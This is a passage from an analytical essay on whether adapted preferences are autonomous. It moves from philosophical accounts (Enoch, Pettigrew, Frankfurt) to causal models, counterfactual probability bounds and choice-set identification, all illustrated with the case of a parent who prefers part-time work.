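Enoch could reply that the activist knows exactly why he joined the group and has arguably made the preference his own. The girls are a harder case because they may never have considered why they dislike cruelty, and it would be odd to demand that they do so before we call the dislike theirs. Enoch could say that the injustice lay in the low opinion of women behind the rules, and that the girls learned from the rules rather than from that opinion, much as the pianist learned from the piano rather than from the locked door. But this reply would depend heavily on the phrase "in the appropriate way", which he has not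 defined.

Pettigrew also thinks the standard may be circular. Whether a society is oppressive depends partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, leaving out any that oppression has distorted. Suppose a society gives women caring roles and men more self-interested ones, and both come to want the roles they will get. Nobody's preferences are extreme, and everyone gets what they want. To decide whether the women's preferences are distorted, we need to know whether the society is oppressive, but that depends on whether their preferences are distorted. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact about whether they are.

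Enoch accepts that the injustice must not consist in the damage to autonomy it is supposed to explain. His standard therefore works best where we can recognise a wrong without examining anyone's preferences, as when a household lets one of its members starve. It helps less in a mild and comfortable case like Pettigrew's, and a wish for part-time work is usually closer to that case than to starvation.

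A more obvious complaint is that applying Enoch's standard fully requires a theory of justice, and people disagree about justice. He replies that we often need only recognise a clear injustice, which does not take a complete theory. He also sees no reason why justice should be irrelevant to whether a preference is someone's own.

On a demanding theory of justice, however, very few preferences would be fully autonomous. Enoch accepts that this would be sad, but blames politics and perhaps the human condition, not his account. This may still be compatible with the requirement that most adults count as autonomous, because he is not describing the minimal autonomy that makes people responsible for what they do. If the woman's preference is not fully autonomous in his sense, the fault lies in her situation, not in her. It does not imply that she is less of an agent, and it is not in itself a reason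 to overrule her.

### Two observers with the same facts

Each standard calls for different information about the woman who starves herself, and several also call for a moral judgment.

| Standard | What an observer would need to find out | Moral judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she wholeheartedly wants to act on this desire | None |
| Christman | How she would react to the way the desire developed | Perhaps, to decide what distorts her reflection |
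| Colburn | Whether the desire's real explanation has to stay hidden from her | None |
| Strong substantive accounts | What she wants | Whether the preference is a bad or wrong one to have |
| Terlazzo | What else she could have chosen when the desire formed | Whether any of it was worth having |
| Enoch | Which conditions shaped the desire, and how strongly | Whether they wronged her |

Suppose that an egalitarian and a libertarian have a complete record of how the parent lost heart, including every nursery fee, job advertisement and conversation. They also know that she would now want a full-time career if childcare had always been affordable. The egalitarian thinks that a just society guarantees childcare, so the town wronged her. The libertarian thinks that parents should bear the costs of raising their children, and that nobody owed her a nursery. If both apply Enoch's standard, the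 egalitarian will find an autonomy deficit, while the libertarian will think that she was unlucky, like the fox. Neither is mistaken about what caused her preference, and more facts about her past would not settle their disagreement.

Enoch expects this kind of disagreement over Mill's example of Mormon polygamy, between liberals outside the community and at least some people within it, about whether bringing up girls there is an injustice. He separates this from the difficulty of finding out whether, and how much, an injustice influenced a woman's preference. Observers who agree about justice could still disagree about which standard to use. A follower of Frankfurt, for example, would ask only whether the parent is wholehearted about her preference now. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on feminist views reports no consensus on which theory of autonomy is correct.

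Causal facts can still settle some of these arguments. If the record showed that the parent had wanted short hours since before her child was born, and would have wanted them just as much with a free nursery next door, the egalitarian and the libertarian could agree that the lack of childcare had not made her preference less her own. They could go on arguing about whether the town should have built the nursery.

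## How can a causal model represent the history of a preference?

The egalitarian and the libertarian knew that the parent would want a full-time career today if childcare had always been affordable. No record of her life could contain that fact, because it concerns a life she did not lead. It has to come from a theory of how her circumstances, beliefs and wishes produced one another. A *structural causal model* makes such a theory exact, using a set of variables and an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of other variables and unobserved factors.

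### Seven variables for one parent

A causal model of why the parent asks for part-time work near home needs at least seven variables. In the table, each *U* stands for everything outside the model that affects one of these variables.

| Variable | What it stands for | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Social conditions, such as nursery fees and local custom | *S* = f(*U*ₛ) |
| *E* | Her earlier options, in the years after the child was born | *E* = f(*S*, *U*ₑ) |
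| *B* | Her beliefs about which jobs she could get and what they would be like | *B* = f(*S*, *E*, *U*ᵦ) |
| *P* | Her underlying preference | *P* = f(*S*, *E*, *B*, *U*ₚ) |
| *N* | Her options now | *N* = f(*S*, *E*, *U*ₙ) |
| *C* | Her choice | *C* = whatever *P* ranks highest among the options that are in *N* and that, according to *B*, she can have |
| *W* | Her words to the assistant | *W* = f(*S*, *P*, *B*, *U*ᵥ) |

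The letter f stands for a different function in each row. Chang (2025) points out in *Individual Causal Inference with Structural Causal Model* that these functions are deterministic. The values of the hidden factors determine everything else, so any uncertainty about the parent is uncertainty about her hidden factors. *U*ₚ might include a placid temperament, or a childhood in a cheerful house with a mother who was home by three.

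In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation. Leaving out an arrow is a claim that the first variable does not directly affect the second. *N* does not appear in the equation for *P*, so a nursery that opens tomorrow could change what the parent chooses but not how she ranks her options. The model would need an arrow from *N* to *P* for someone who talks herself into disliking offices and drops the dislike as soon as she can work in one.

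The equations also must not be circular, although in life influence often runs both ways. Options affect preferences, but preferences also affect options, since parents who want a career search harder for a nursery. A fuller model would handle this by giving each variable a date, so that what she wanted at 25 helps determine her options at 30, which help determine what she wants at 35.

*P* ranks every option, including those the parent has never had, and each option includes its consequences. In the earlier example, full-time work would leave her better off than part-time work if the nursery were free, but worse off if she had to pay the fees. If money is what matters to her, she ranks the full-time job with the free nursery first, the part-time job second and the full-time job with fees last. The fees determine which of these options are in *N*, but they don't change the ranking.

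Pettigrew attaches consequences to options in the same way when he describes the gay man in a religious community. If the man prefers a relationship with a woman and a place in the community to a relationship with a man and expulsion, he has only compared two bundles. His preference has adapted if he would still prefer the relationship with a woman when neither relationship affected his place in the community.

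The five histories behind the parent's request run along different arrows:

- If she would have wanted short hours in any circumstances, the important arrow is the one from her own hidden factors, *U*ₚ, to *P*.
- If her preference adapted, it is the arrow from *E* to *P*. The influence may also pass through *B*, for example if she came to believe that nurseries harm children because she could not have one.
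- If she is making a constrained choice, high fees act through *S* → *N* → *C* and leave *P* alone. The arrow from *E* to *N* can make matters worse, because employers may be wary of someone who has spent years at home.
- If she is mistaken about local employers, the arrows from *B* to *C* and *W* explain what she does and says. Those from *S* and *E* to *B* explain how she came by the mistake.
- If she says "part-time" because her mother-in-law is listening, the arrow runs from *S* to *W* without passing through *P*.

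The arrow from *S* to *P* covers a custom that teaches girls to want short hours before they have any options to lose, which none of the five histories quite describes.

### The question in symbols

To find out whether the lack of childcare produced the parent's preference, we ask what *P* would be for this same person if *E* had been different. We replace the equation for *E* with "childcare was affordable" and leave the other equations and her hidden factors unchanged. The result is her counterfactual ranking, which we can compare with her actual one. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these models, writes the replacement as do(*E* = affordable childcare).

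Observing parents who had childcare is different from providing childcare to parents. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the fact that people eat more ice cream when they wear fewer clothes. Hot weather causes both, so getting people to wear fewer clothes would not make them eat more ice cream. Local custom can similarly cause both *E* and *P*.

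The question also differs from the one researchers usually ask about choices. Kamal and Farooq (2024), in *A deep causal inference model for interpretable travel behaviour analysis*, estimate that shortening Londoners' optional trips would raise the potential use of public transport, walking and cycling by 47%. They treat people's attitudes to travel as confounders and try to separate their influence from the policy's. In the parent's model, this would amount to predicting a new *C* from a change in *N*, whereas explaining where a preference came from means treating *P* as an effect.

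### Three steps and four types of parent

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: infer the person's hidden factors from what we know about her (abduction), change the condition (action), and predict what would follow for someone with those factors (prediction).

In a simplified case, let *E* be whether a parent had affordable childcare, and let *P* be whether she would rather have part-time work than full-time work with good childcare. Her hidden factors then matter only through which preference she would have with affordable childcare and which she would have without it, so there are four possible combinations. The shares of parents below are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because nobody can observe the same parent both with and without affordable childcare.

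| Type of parent | Share | Prefers, if she lacked childcare | Prefers, if she had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time regardless | 30% | Part-time | Part-time |
| Part-time only if she lacked childcare | 30% | Part-time | Full-time |
| Never part-time | 40% | Full-time | Full-time |
| Part-time only if she had childcare | 0% | Full-time | Part-time |

Suppose a parent lacked childcare and prefers part-time work. The "never" type is ruled out, since such a parent would prefer full-time work, and there is nobody in the last row. She must belong to one of the first two types, which are equally common, so each has a probability of 50%. Now change the condition and give her childcare. If she is the "regardless" type, she still prefers part-time work, but if she is the "only if she lacked childcare" type, she prefers full-time work. The probability that the lack of childcare made the difference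 is therefore

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.50.

This is the *probability of necessity*, the chance that an outcome which followed a condition would not have occurred without that condition. The calculation assumes that each of the four types is as common among parents who had childcare as among those who did not. If towns with few nurseries have more "regardless" parents, because custom there discourages both nurseries and careers, the probability for a parent in such a town is below 50%.

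If no parent had childcare, 60% would prefer part-time work, and if every parent had it, 30% would. A town council that gave out nursery places by lottery would therefore find an average effect of 30 percentage points, but the chance that the lack of childcare changed this particular parent's preference is 50%.

The same table can help question a preference that people usually accept, such as that of a parent who had childcare and prefers full-time work. She is either the "only if she lacked childcare" type or the "never" type, so the probability that she would have come to prefer part-time work without childcare is 30/70, or about 43%. Her preference for full-time work may depend on her past options, just as another parent's preference for part-time work does.

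More facts about the parent improve the inference in the first step. Suppose she turned down a full-time job before her child was born, and that 80% of "regardless" parents would have done so but only 20% of those who prefer part-time work because they lacked childcare. The probability that the lack of childcare made the difference then falls from 50% to 20%. But even a lot of information will usually leave several possibilities open. Chang notes that in a model with fifty hidden factors and only two observed facts about a person, infinitely many combinations of the factors would generally fit those facts. The first step should therefore produce a range of possible people with a probability for each, as it did for the parent.

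### Separating the routes

Even if we know that the lack of childcare changed the parent's preference, it could have done so through months of happy afternoons with her child or through repeated disappointment. Adding variables between *E* and *P* lets the model represent these paths separately.

Researchers on discrimination use the same technique. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, describe its standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to more competitive ones. In Pearl's diagram of the case, sex can affect admission directly or through the choice of department. The *total effect* of sex includes both routes, while a *path-specific effect* includes only one. We calculate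 a path-specific effect by changing the cause along that route while everything else responds as if the cause had stayed the same.

For the parent, let *T* be 1 if she spends her afternoons at home with the child and 0 if not, and let *D* be 1 if she has met one disappointment after another and 0 if not. Both are 1 if she lacked childcare and 0 if she had it. Suppose the strength of her preference for part-time work is

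*P* = −30 + 20*T* + 20*D*,

where a positive score means that she prefers part-time work and a negative one that she prefers full-time work. With childcare she scores −30, and without it +10. The total effect of lacking childcare is 40 points, half of it through the afternoons and half through the disappointment.

The split between the two routes is less clear if we only ask which job she prefers. If we start from the life with childcare and add only the afternoons, she scores −10, so she still wants to work full-time. Adding only the disappointment gives the same result, so neither route would have been enough to change her mind. But removing either one from her actual life also gives −10, so both were necessary. The question "Was it love or resignation?" therefore has no single answer for this parent, even if we know every number in the model.

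In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew argues that how a preference formed matters morally. He compares several preferences that formed under unjust social pressure. One person grows up in a family that punishes any self-interest, and comes to want what others want because being sincerely selfless is safer than pretending. Another learns from films, lessons and parents that only a productive life has value, and so agrees to a dangerous operation in order to keep working. A third person, Holt, never wanted children but has one to escape stigma and a partner's pressure. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenting, and games that once seemed dull now seem a way of growing close.

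Pettigrew thinks that Holt could give fully effective consent to a second child, but that there is something wrong with accepting a gift from the selfless person or operating on the worker. Punishment leaves people little room to decide for themselves what to value, and one-sided information denies them the resources to do so. Pressure that only exposes someone to something for a long time leaves them freer to make up their own mind about it. In the parent's model, punishment by custom acts along the arrow from *S* to *P*, one-sided information acts through *B*, and experience like Holt's acts through *T*.

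The model doesn't show which of these routes should worry us. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, makes a similar point about hiring. Past discrimination can leave a candidate with weaker qualifications, so an employer who looks only at qualifications still passes on some of the effect of race. Whether this counts as discrimination by the employer depends on a judgment about what it is fair to consider. Likewise, Pettigrew and a follower of Frankfurt could agree on the size of every path-specific effect in the parent's history and still disagree about whether her preference was free.

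### When two constraints would each have been enough

The calculation for the four types used a *but-for* test to determine whether the outcome would have occurred without the supposed cause. The US Supreme Court used this test in a 2020 decision on sex discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the decision's instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

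Changing one constraint at a time can miss the causes of a preference when either of two constraints would have been enough to produce it. Suppose a mother had no affordable childcare, and every local employer refused to give full-time jobs to mothers of young children. Either obstacle alone would have worn away her wish for a career. Removing only one would not have changed the outcome, so an assistant that checked them one by one would conclude that neither had shaped her preference. Yet if she had faced neither obstacle, she would still want a career.

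The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation*, which concerns what caused an outcome in one particular case. Their 2005 version lets us suppose that other circumstances were different before applying the but-for test. If the employers had been willing to hire her, she would have kept the wish with childcare and lost it without childcare, so the lack of childcare is a cause. By the same reasoning, the employers' refusal is also a cause. Halpern's stricter 2015 revision lets us hold other circumstances fixed only as they actually were. Under that version, neither obstacle alone is a cause, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause.

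If we could suppose any circumstances we liked, almost anything could count as a cause. Imagine that the employers would have refused her, but she never found out because she had no childcare and so never applied. The lack of childcare still fails the but-for test, since with childcare she would have applied, been turned down and stopped wanting a career anyway. But if we give her childcare and hold fixed the fact that she received no refusal, she keeps her wish for a career, so the lack of childcare is a cause under both versions of the definition. The employers' policy is not a cause under either version. To make her preference depend on the policy, we would have to suppose that she had childcare, which the 2015 version rules out because she had none. The 2005 version allows this, but it also requires that the policy still produce the preference when other events, such as whether she received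 a refusal, are set to what actually happened. The policy fails this requirement because she received no refusal. This seems right, since a refusal that never reached her can't have discouraged her.

Identifying something as an actual cause does not settle whether it created an autonomy deficit. For Enoch, the size of the deficit depends partly on how dominant the injustice was among the preference's causes, and both versions of the definition identify causes without measuring their dominance.

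### The same room, justly and unjustly

Enoch describes a kidnapped pianist whose love of the piano outlasts his captivity. The kidnapping passes the but-for test, since he would not have taken up the piano at home. But Enoch also requires that the shaping of the preference was sensitive to the injustice. To express this, the model needs one variable for the room he is in and another for whether he is there unjustly.

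We can then compare the kidnapped man with one who spends the same years in the same room, with the same piano, under a lawful and justified quarantine. If both come to love playing, the confinement caused the preference but its injustice made no difference. The injustice did make a difference if the kidnapped man plays only because he is desperate to feel that his captors have not defeated him, and the quarantined man would never have played.

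A comparison like this is hard to set up for many real injustices. Consider a woman who learned to go hungry because her family treated her unfairly, slapping her and feeding the boys first. We can't remove the injustice and keep the slaps and the half-empty plate, because the injustice consists of them.

### Can gender be a variable?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a related objection to causal models of social categories. Pearl's models depend on *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one part of the model without changing the rest. They argue that sex violates this assumption, because many of its supposed effects are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society.

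Hu and Kohler-Hausmann start with the example of a diagram that shows being Catholic as a cause of going to Mass on Sunday. If the model were modular, we could have every Catholic go to a synagogue on Saturday instead, without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. They find this absurd. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Similarly, they argue, the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means in a society that has it. A diagram that shows sex causing the choice of department therefore treats the two as separate when they partly overlap.

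Suppose someone asks whether the parent would prefer part-time work if she had been a man. Part of being a woman in her town may be that people expect her to look after the child, and that employers and relatives treat her accordingly. If so, a model that changes her gender but keeps those expectations fixed doesn't describe any real person. Similarly, for class, part of being poor is having few options, so we can't make her rich in the model while keeping her past options the same.

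The lack of childcare is a better candidate for a variable, since councils open and close nurseries without changing anyone's gender. But the objection still partly applies. In a town where people think only neglectful mothers use nurseries, giving one mother a free place would be very different from giving every parent one. She might refuse the place if taking it marked her out as neglectful, but gladly accept it if all her neighbours had taken places too. "If childcare had been affordable" could mean either change, so the modeller has to specify which.

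Weinberger defends causal tests by pointing out that experimenters don't need to change a person's race or gender. In one study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan instead changed a signal of race, sending employers similar résumés under names that sounded either white or Black. The white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

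This reply works for single events in the parent's history. We can sensibly ask, for example, whether a careers adviser would have sneered at the same ambitions on a form with a boy's name. The reply helps much less with the history as a whole. Weinberger notes that a rejected job candidate presumably isn't asking whether she would have been hired if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race, since she might then never have applied. But someone who asks where a preference came from is often asking about the whole life. Weinberger also accepts that causal claims lose their clear meaning when the list of signals to change is endless, and that his method can't separate the influence of race from that of class.

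Mossé and colleagues think Weinberger avoids the difficulty by treating names, schools and social position only as signals of race, when some of them may be part of it. They propose using two models at different levels of detail, and illustrate this with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. One model can contain the colour red and another the exact shades, such as crimson and scarlet. An object can't change from red to blue without changing shade, but this isn't a problem as long as colour and shade are in separate models. The colour model works because swapping any red shade for any blue one has the same effect on the bird. Similarly, a broad model could contain race or gender, and a detailed one could contain the names, expectations and opportunities that make it up.

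This removes the logical problem, but people may respond less uniformly to the parts of gender than the bird does to shades of red. Mossé and colleagues accept that the parts of a social category can have different effects, and that choosing which of them to vary is partly a moral decision. They cite the Supreme Court case of a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The judges disagreed about whether to compare him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept the job, or a woman attracted to women, who would have lost it. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* argues more generally that tests of discrimination are possible but always rest on a theory of what race is and a view of fair treatment.

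The parent's case has the same ambiguity. If she had been a father, she might have had a wife at home to look after the child, or she might have been raising it alone. A father with a wife at home might never have thought of part-time work, while a father on his own might have asked for exactly what she is asking for. We can't say whether her gender explains her preference until someone chooses which father to compare her with, but we may still be able to say whether the nursery fees do.

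## What evidence would settle where a preference came from?

A town council that wanted to know the real shares of the four types of parent would have to estimate them from data, and no amount of the wrong kind of data would let it do so. A kind of data *identifies* a quantity if we could work out the quantity from enough of that data. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines this by comparing models. If two causal models that we can't otherwise rule out predict the same data but give different values for the quantity, the data do not identify it.

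Choices made under a constraint fail this test. In the earlier example, full-time work pays £1,900 a month and part-time work pays £800, so a parent who cares only about the money will work full-time once the nursery costs less than £1,100.

| Monthly nursery fee | Parent making a constrained choice | Parent whose preference adapted | Parent who always wanted short hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,400 | Part-time | Part-time | Part-time |
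| £1,200 | Part-time | Part-time | Part-time |
| £1,000 | Full-time | Part-time | Part-time |
| Free | Full-time | Part-time | Part-time |

If fees never fell below £1,100, a researcher could record these parents' jobs for twenty years and still not know which parent was which. A lower fee would show which parent was making a constrained choice, but no fee would distinguish the other two, because they now want the same thing.

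### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers. The lowest covers what we would observe, such as how common a preference for part-time work is among parents who lack childcare. The middle covers what would happen if we intervened, such as how common the preference would be if the council gave every parent childcare. The top covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular parent who lacked childcare and prefers part-time work would have preferred it even with childcare.

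Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, for almost every structural causal model, even complete knowledge of one of these layers leaves something undetermined in the layer above. This result is called the *causal hierarchy theorem*. "Almost every" means that if we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

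Observations alone never determine the effects of an intervention, because for any causal model there is another that predicts the same observations but different effects of intervening. This is the problem of confounding, as in a town where a belief about mothers explains both the shortage of nurseries and the preference for part-time work.

More surprisingly, experiments also leave questions open. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a patient who took a drug and died, although a trial had found that the drug made no difference to survival on average. The trial's result doesn't settle whether the patient would have survived without the drug. The same can happen with childcare. Suppose two towns, Ashby and Barton, each hand out nursery places by lottery.

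| | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time regardless | 50% | 0% |
| Part-time only if she lacked childcare | 0% | 50% |
| Never part-time | 50% | 0% |
| Part-time only if she had childcare | 0% | 50% |
| **Lottery losers who prefer part-time** | 50% | 50% |
| **Lottery winners who prefer part-time** | 50% | 50% |

Both councils would find that childcare had no average effect on what parents want. But a parent in Ashby who lost the lottery and prefers part-time work would also have preferred it after winning, while such a parent in Barton would not have. Repeating the lottery with a million parents would not reveal this difference.

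The theorem implies only that some questions in the higher layer stay open. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) goes further, holding that experiments alone cannot answer any question about what would have happened to people who have already had a treatment. But if no lottery winner preferred part-time work, for example, we could be sure that every loser who preferred it would have wanted a full-time job with childcare. The theorem also doesn't establish how large our uncertainty is, and it might be too small to matter. And the theorem applies to someone who has only lower-layer data and assumes nothing else about the model. Bareinboim and colleagues add that it is not a general impossibility result, since much of their field is about finding modest assumptions that make causal questions answerable.

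Some systems are exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that experiments settle every counterfactual in a causal model with no randomness in its hidden factors. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that the unusual structure of language models makes all three layers coincide, at least for questions that condition only on the variable at the root of the model. That could help someone study a language model's answers, but it doesn't help the language model work out a user's past, because the user doesn't have that structure.

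### What a perfect lottery leaves open

Suppose a council ran a flawless lottery for childcare years ago and can now measure what every participant really prefers. Among those who went without childcare, 60% prefer part-time work, compared with 30% of those who had it. The parent lost the lottery and prefers part-time work. How likely is it that the lack of childcare made the difference?

The earlier calculation gave 50%, but it assumed that no parent would prefer part-time work only if she had childcare. Such parents could well exist. A mother who uses a nursery might miss her child and want shorter hours, but she would have wanted full-time office work if she had spent three years at home instead. Let *c* be the share of parents like her.

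Among parents with childcare, those who prefer part-time work are either the "regardless" type or this type. Together they make up 30%, so the "regardless" share is 30% − *c*. Among parents without childcare, those who prefer part-time work are either "regardless" or "only if she lacked childcare". Together they make up 60%, so the "only if she lacked childcare" share is 30% + *c*. The probability of necessity is therefore

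(30% + *c*) / 60%.

Since the "regardless" share can't be negative, *c* can be anything from 0% to 30%.

| Part-time only if she had childcare (*c*) | Part-time regardless | Part-time only if she lacked childcare | Never part-time | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 67% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 83% |
| 30% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 100% |

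Every row fits the lottery perfectly, so the answer for the parent is somewhere between 50% and 100%. It is exactly 50% only if nobody reacts to childcare in the opposite direction, an assumption Tian and Pearl call *monotonicity*. They show that in any such experiment, if a share *p* prefers part-time work without childcare and a smaller share *q* prefers it with childcare, the probability of necessity is at least (*p* − *q*)/*p* and at most the smaller of 1 and (1 − *q*)/*p*. They also prove that narrowing these bounds requires further data or assumptions.

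The bounds matter in court, where a claimant may have to show that a drug or chemical "more probably than not" caused an illness. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that exposure more than double the risk. A preference for part-time work is exactly twice as common without childcare, so the parent would narrowly fail this test, even though the probability that lack of childcare caused the preference could be as high as 100%.

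Tian and Pearl also discuss an objection by David Freedman and Philip Stark, who suggest considering only people who share the claimant's characteristics. Matching on every characteristic would leave only the claimant, and the probability would be either zero or one. Tian and Pearl reply that we should use the most specific features for which we have reliable data. On that view, the range from 50% to 100% describes parents who look the same in the council's records, though the parent herself either would have wanted a career or would not.

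### Adding what happens outside the lottery

A survey of parents who had to find their own childcare is a poor guide to causes by itself, but combining it with a lottery can narrow the range. Suppose the survey and the lottery drew on the same population, and half of the surveyed parents had no childcare. Of those parents, 80% prefer part-time work, compared with 10% of the parents who had childcare.

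Of 100 parents in the survey, 50 had childcare and 50 did not. The lottery implies that 30 of the 100 would prefer part-time work if they all had childcare. Only 5 of the 50 who had it prefer part-time work, so the other 25 must be among the 50 who lacked it. By combining the experiment and the survey, we can answer a question that neither could answer alone: how many parents without childcare would have preferred part-time work even with it? *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places such questions in the top layer because they ask how people would have responded to a condition they did not experience.

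The question about the individual parent still has no exact answer. Of the 50 parents without childcare, 40 prefer part-time work and 10 prefer full-time work. If they all had childcare, 25 would prefer part-time work, and anywhere from none to all of the 10 could be among them. So between 15 and 25 of the 40 would have preferred part-time work anyway, and the chance that the lack of childcare made the difference is between 37.5% and 62.5%. If having childcare would not switch any parent's preference from full-time to part-time work, the chance is exactly 37.5%.

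The range can reach below 50% because parents who would want short hours with or without a nursery may not look for one. Such parents would then be more common among all parents without a nursery than among those who lost a lottery for a place.

Combining experimental and observational data can matter even more. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In a clinical trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die when they take it and 14 in 1,000 die when they do not. From these figures alone, there might seem to be a 12.5% chance that the drug caused a particular user's death. But among patients who choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Together, the figures imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug, because the patients who would have died anyway had all chosen not to take it.

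The comparison can also show that an assumption is false. If nobody reacts to childcare in the opposite direction, the share of surveyed parents who prefer part-time work must lie between the lottery's 30% and 60%, as the example's 45% does. A share of 65% would mean that either some parents react in the opposite direction or the survey and the lottery reached different populations.

More detail about each parent can also help. Mueller (2021), a thesis supervised by Pearl, notes that bounds like these are often too loose to be informative, while the assumptions needed for an exact answer are often too strong to defend. Mueller narrows the bounds by using a causal model and people's other characteristics. Suppose that half of the parents in the lottery had worked full-time before their child was born. Among them, 60% of those without childcare prefer part-time work, compared with 10% of those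 with it. For the other half, the figures are 60% and 50%. The overall results are still 60% and 30%, but the probability of necessity is now at least 83% for a parent who used to work full-time, and between 17% and 83% for one who did not. Knowing whether a parent used to work full-time would therefore tell an assistant a lot, but only if the lottery had been run.

### From jobs to preferences

So far the council has been able to see what parents prefer. In practice it would see which jobs they take, but not which others they could have taken. Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers, patients and insurance customers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that many combinations of preferences and choice sets can produce the same choices.

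Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, ask what we can learn about people's preferences from their choices if we know only the minimum number of options each person had. If the minimum is one, we learn nothing, because a person with a single option will take it whatever she wants. Suppose instead that a town has three kinds of job, one of them part-time, and every parent can take at least two of them, so nobody has to take the kind she likes least. If 60% of parents work part-time, at most 40% can rank part-time work last, but anywhere from none to all of the parents could rank it first.

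This is modest, but it allows people's options to depend on their tastes in any way. That matters for studying adaptation, because the same custom may limit what a woman can do and shape what she wants. With further assumptions about how people weigh risks, Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the household pays. The households' decisions can be explained only if more than three in four chose from a limited set of deductibles. Earlier studies had reported risk aversion that seemed implausibly strong, but these data were consistent with low levels. Researchers who leave out a limit on people's options can easily mistake it for a taste.

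Price changes may also help show which options people considered. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) starts from a symmetry in standard models of choice. If people compare all the available insurance plans, raising the price of their current plan by $100 should cause as much switching as cutting the price of every rival plan by $100. But people who look around only when their own plan gets worse will respond to the price rise and miss the cuts. The paper shows that, in two common kinds of model, the size of this asymmetry is enough to work out how likely people are to consider each option. In a laboratory test where the researchers knew which of ten goods each participant could choose, the method recovered the right probabilities from the choices alone.

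Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied Medicare Part D, the US scheme for prescription drug insurance, where more than 90% of members stay in the same plan. If members stay because changing plans is a nuisance, automatically moving them to a cheaper plan should achieve little, because they will opt out. If they stay because they never look at other plans, moving them could help. The study found a lot of inattention. It estimated that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, but that moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones.

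The method is less suited to a missing nursery. The asymmetry appears when a change in price also changes which options people consider, but a change in wages won't bring a nursery to a town that has none. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) shows that responses stay symmetric when choice sets are limited but stable, as long as people's choices don't otherwise depend on how much money they have. It also gives an example of a market where everyone considers every option but responses are still asymmetric, because choices do depend on how much money people have. It would be hard to rule out this effect of money for a parent living on £800 a month.

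Many of these methods also work poorly when limits and tastes are related. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* allows what people consider to depend on their preferences in almost any way, but it needs variables that each affect the appeal of only one option. A new bus route that passes a single employer might be an example.

*Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (Allen, 2024) explains why ordinary price variation may never be enough. If prices stay within some range, we cannot distinguish an option that people never consider from one that they dislike too much to choose at any price in that range. Nursery fees that never fall below £1,100 present this problem. In Allen's model, the benefit of making people consider a neglected option could then be zero or any positive amount.

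The council may not always need to separate tastes from options. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that we can calculate how much money would compensate people for a price change without knowing which options they considered. The options must stay the same, and we must know how demand depends on prices and incomes. In one of their examples, a government could calculate what the United Kingdom's 20% tax on private-school fees, introduced in January 2025, cost families without knowing which schools they had considered. If higher prices make people consider fewer options, the method gives a range instead of a single amount.

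But this kind of compensation depends on what people want now. A parent who has stopped wanting a career would need no compensation if nursery fees rose, so the result does not address Sen's worry about people who have learned to want less.

### Changing the options

Opening a free nursery would reveal constrained choices more reliably than small changes in fees would, but only if parents knew about it, trusted it to stay open and could use it without stigma. We would also have to assume that the offer did not change what parents wanted, as it might for a parent who had talked herself into disliking working in an office.

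Even offering people several sets of options can leave many explanations for their choices. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, give an abstract example with three options, which we can call part-time work, full-time work and self-employment. A person chooses part-time over full-time work, full-time work over self-employment, and self-employment over part-time work. Offered all three, she chooses part-time work. No single ranking can explain these choices if she considers every option offered. If she sometimes overlooks options, she might rank part-time work first and have overlooked it when she chose self-employment. But under a slightly different theory of attention, she might rank part-time work last and have overlooked the alternatives whenever she chose it.

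Akgün and Gerasimou count every explanation that their models allow. For four choices, they find 11 under one theory of attention and 6 under the other. In experiments with five options and 16 different menus, most participants' choices fitted a single ranking, but some of the others' choices had hundreds of thousands of possible explanations. Criteria that favour explanations closer to ordinary rational choice removed most of these. Such criteria are reasonable, but they are assumptions about the person rather than further observations.

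### Following people and asking them

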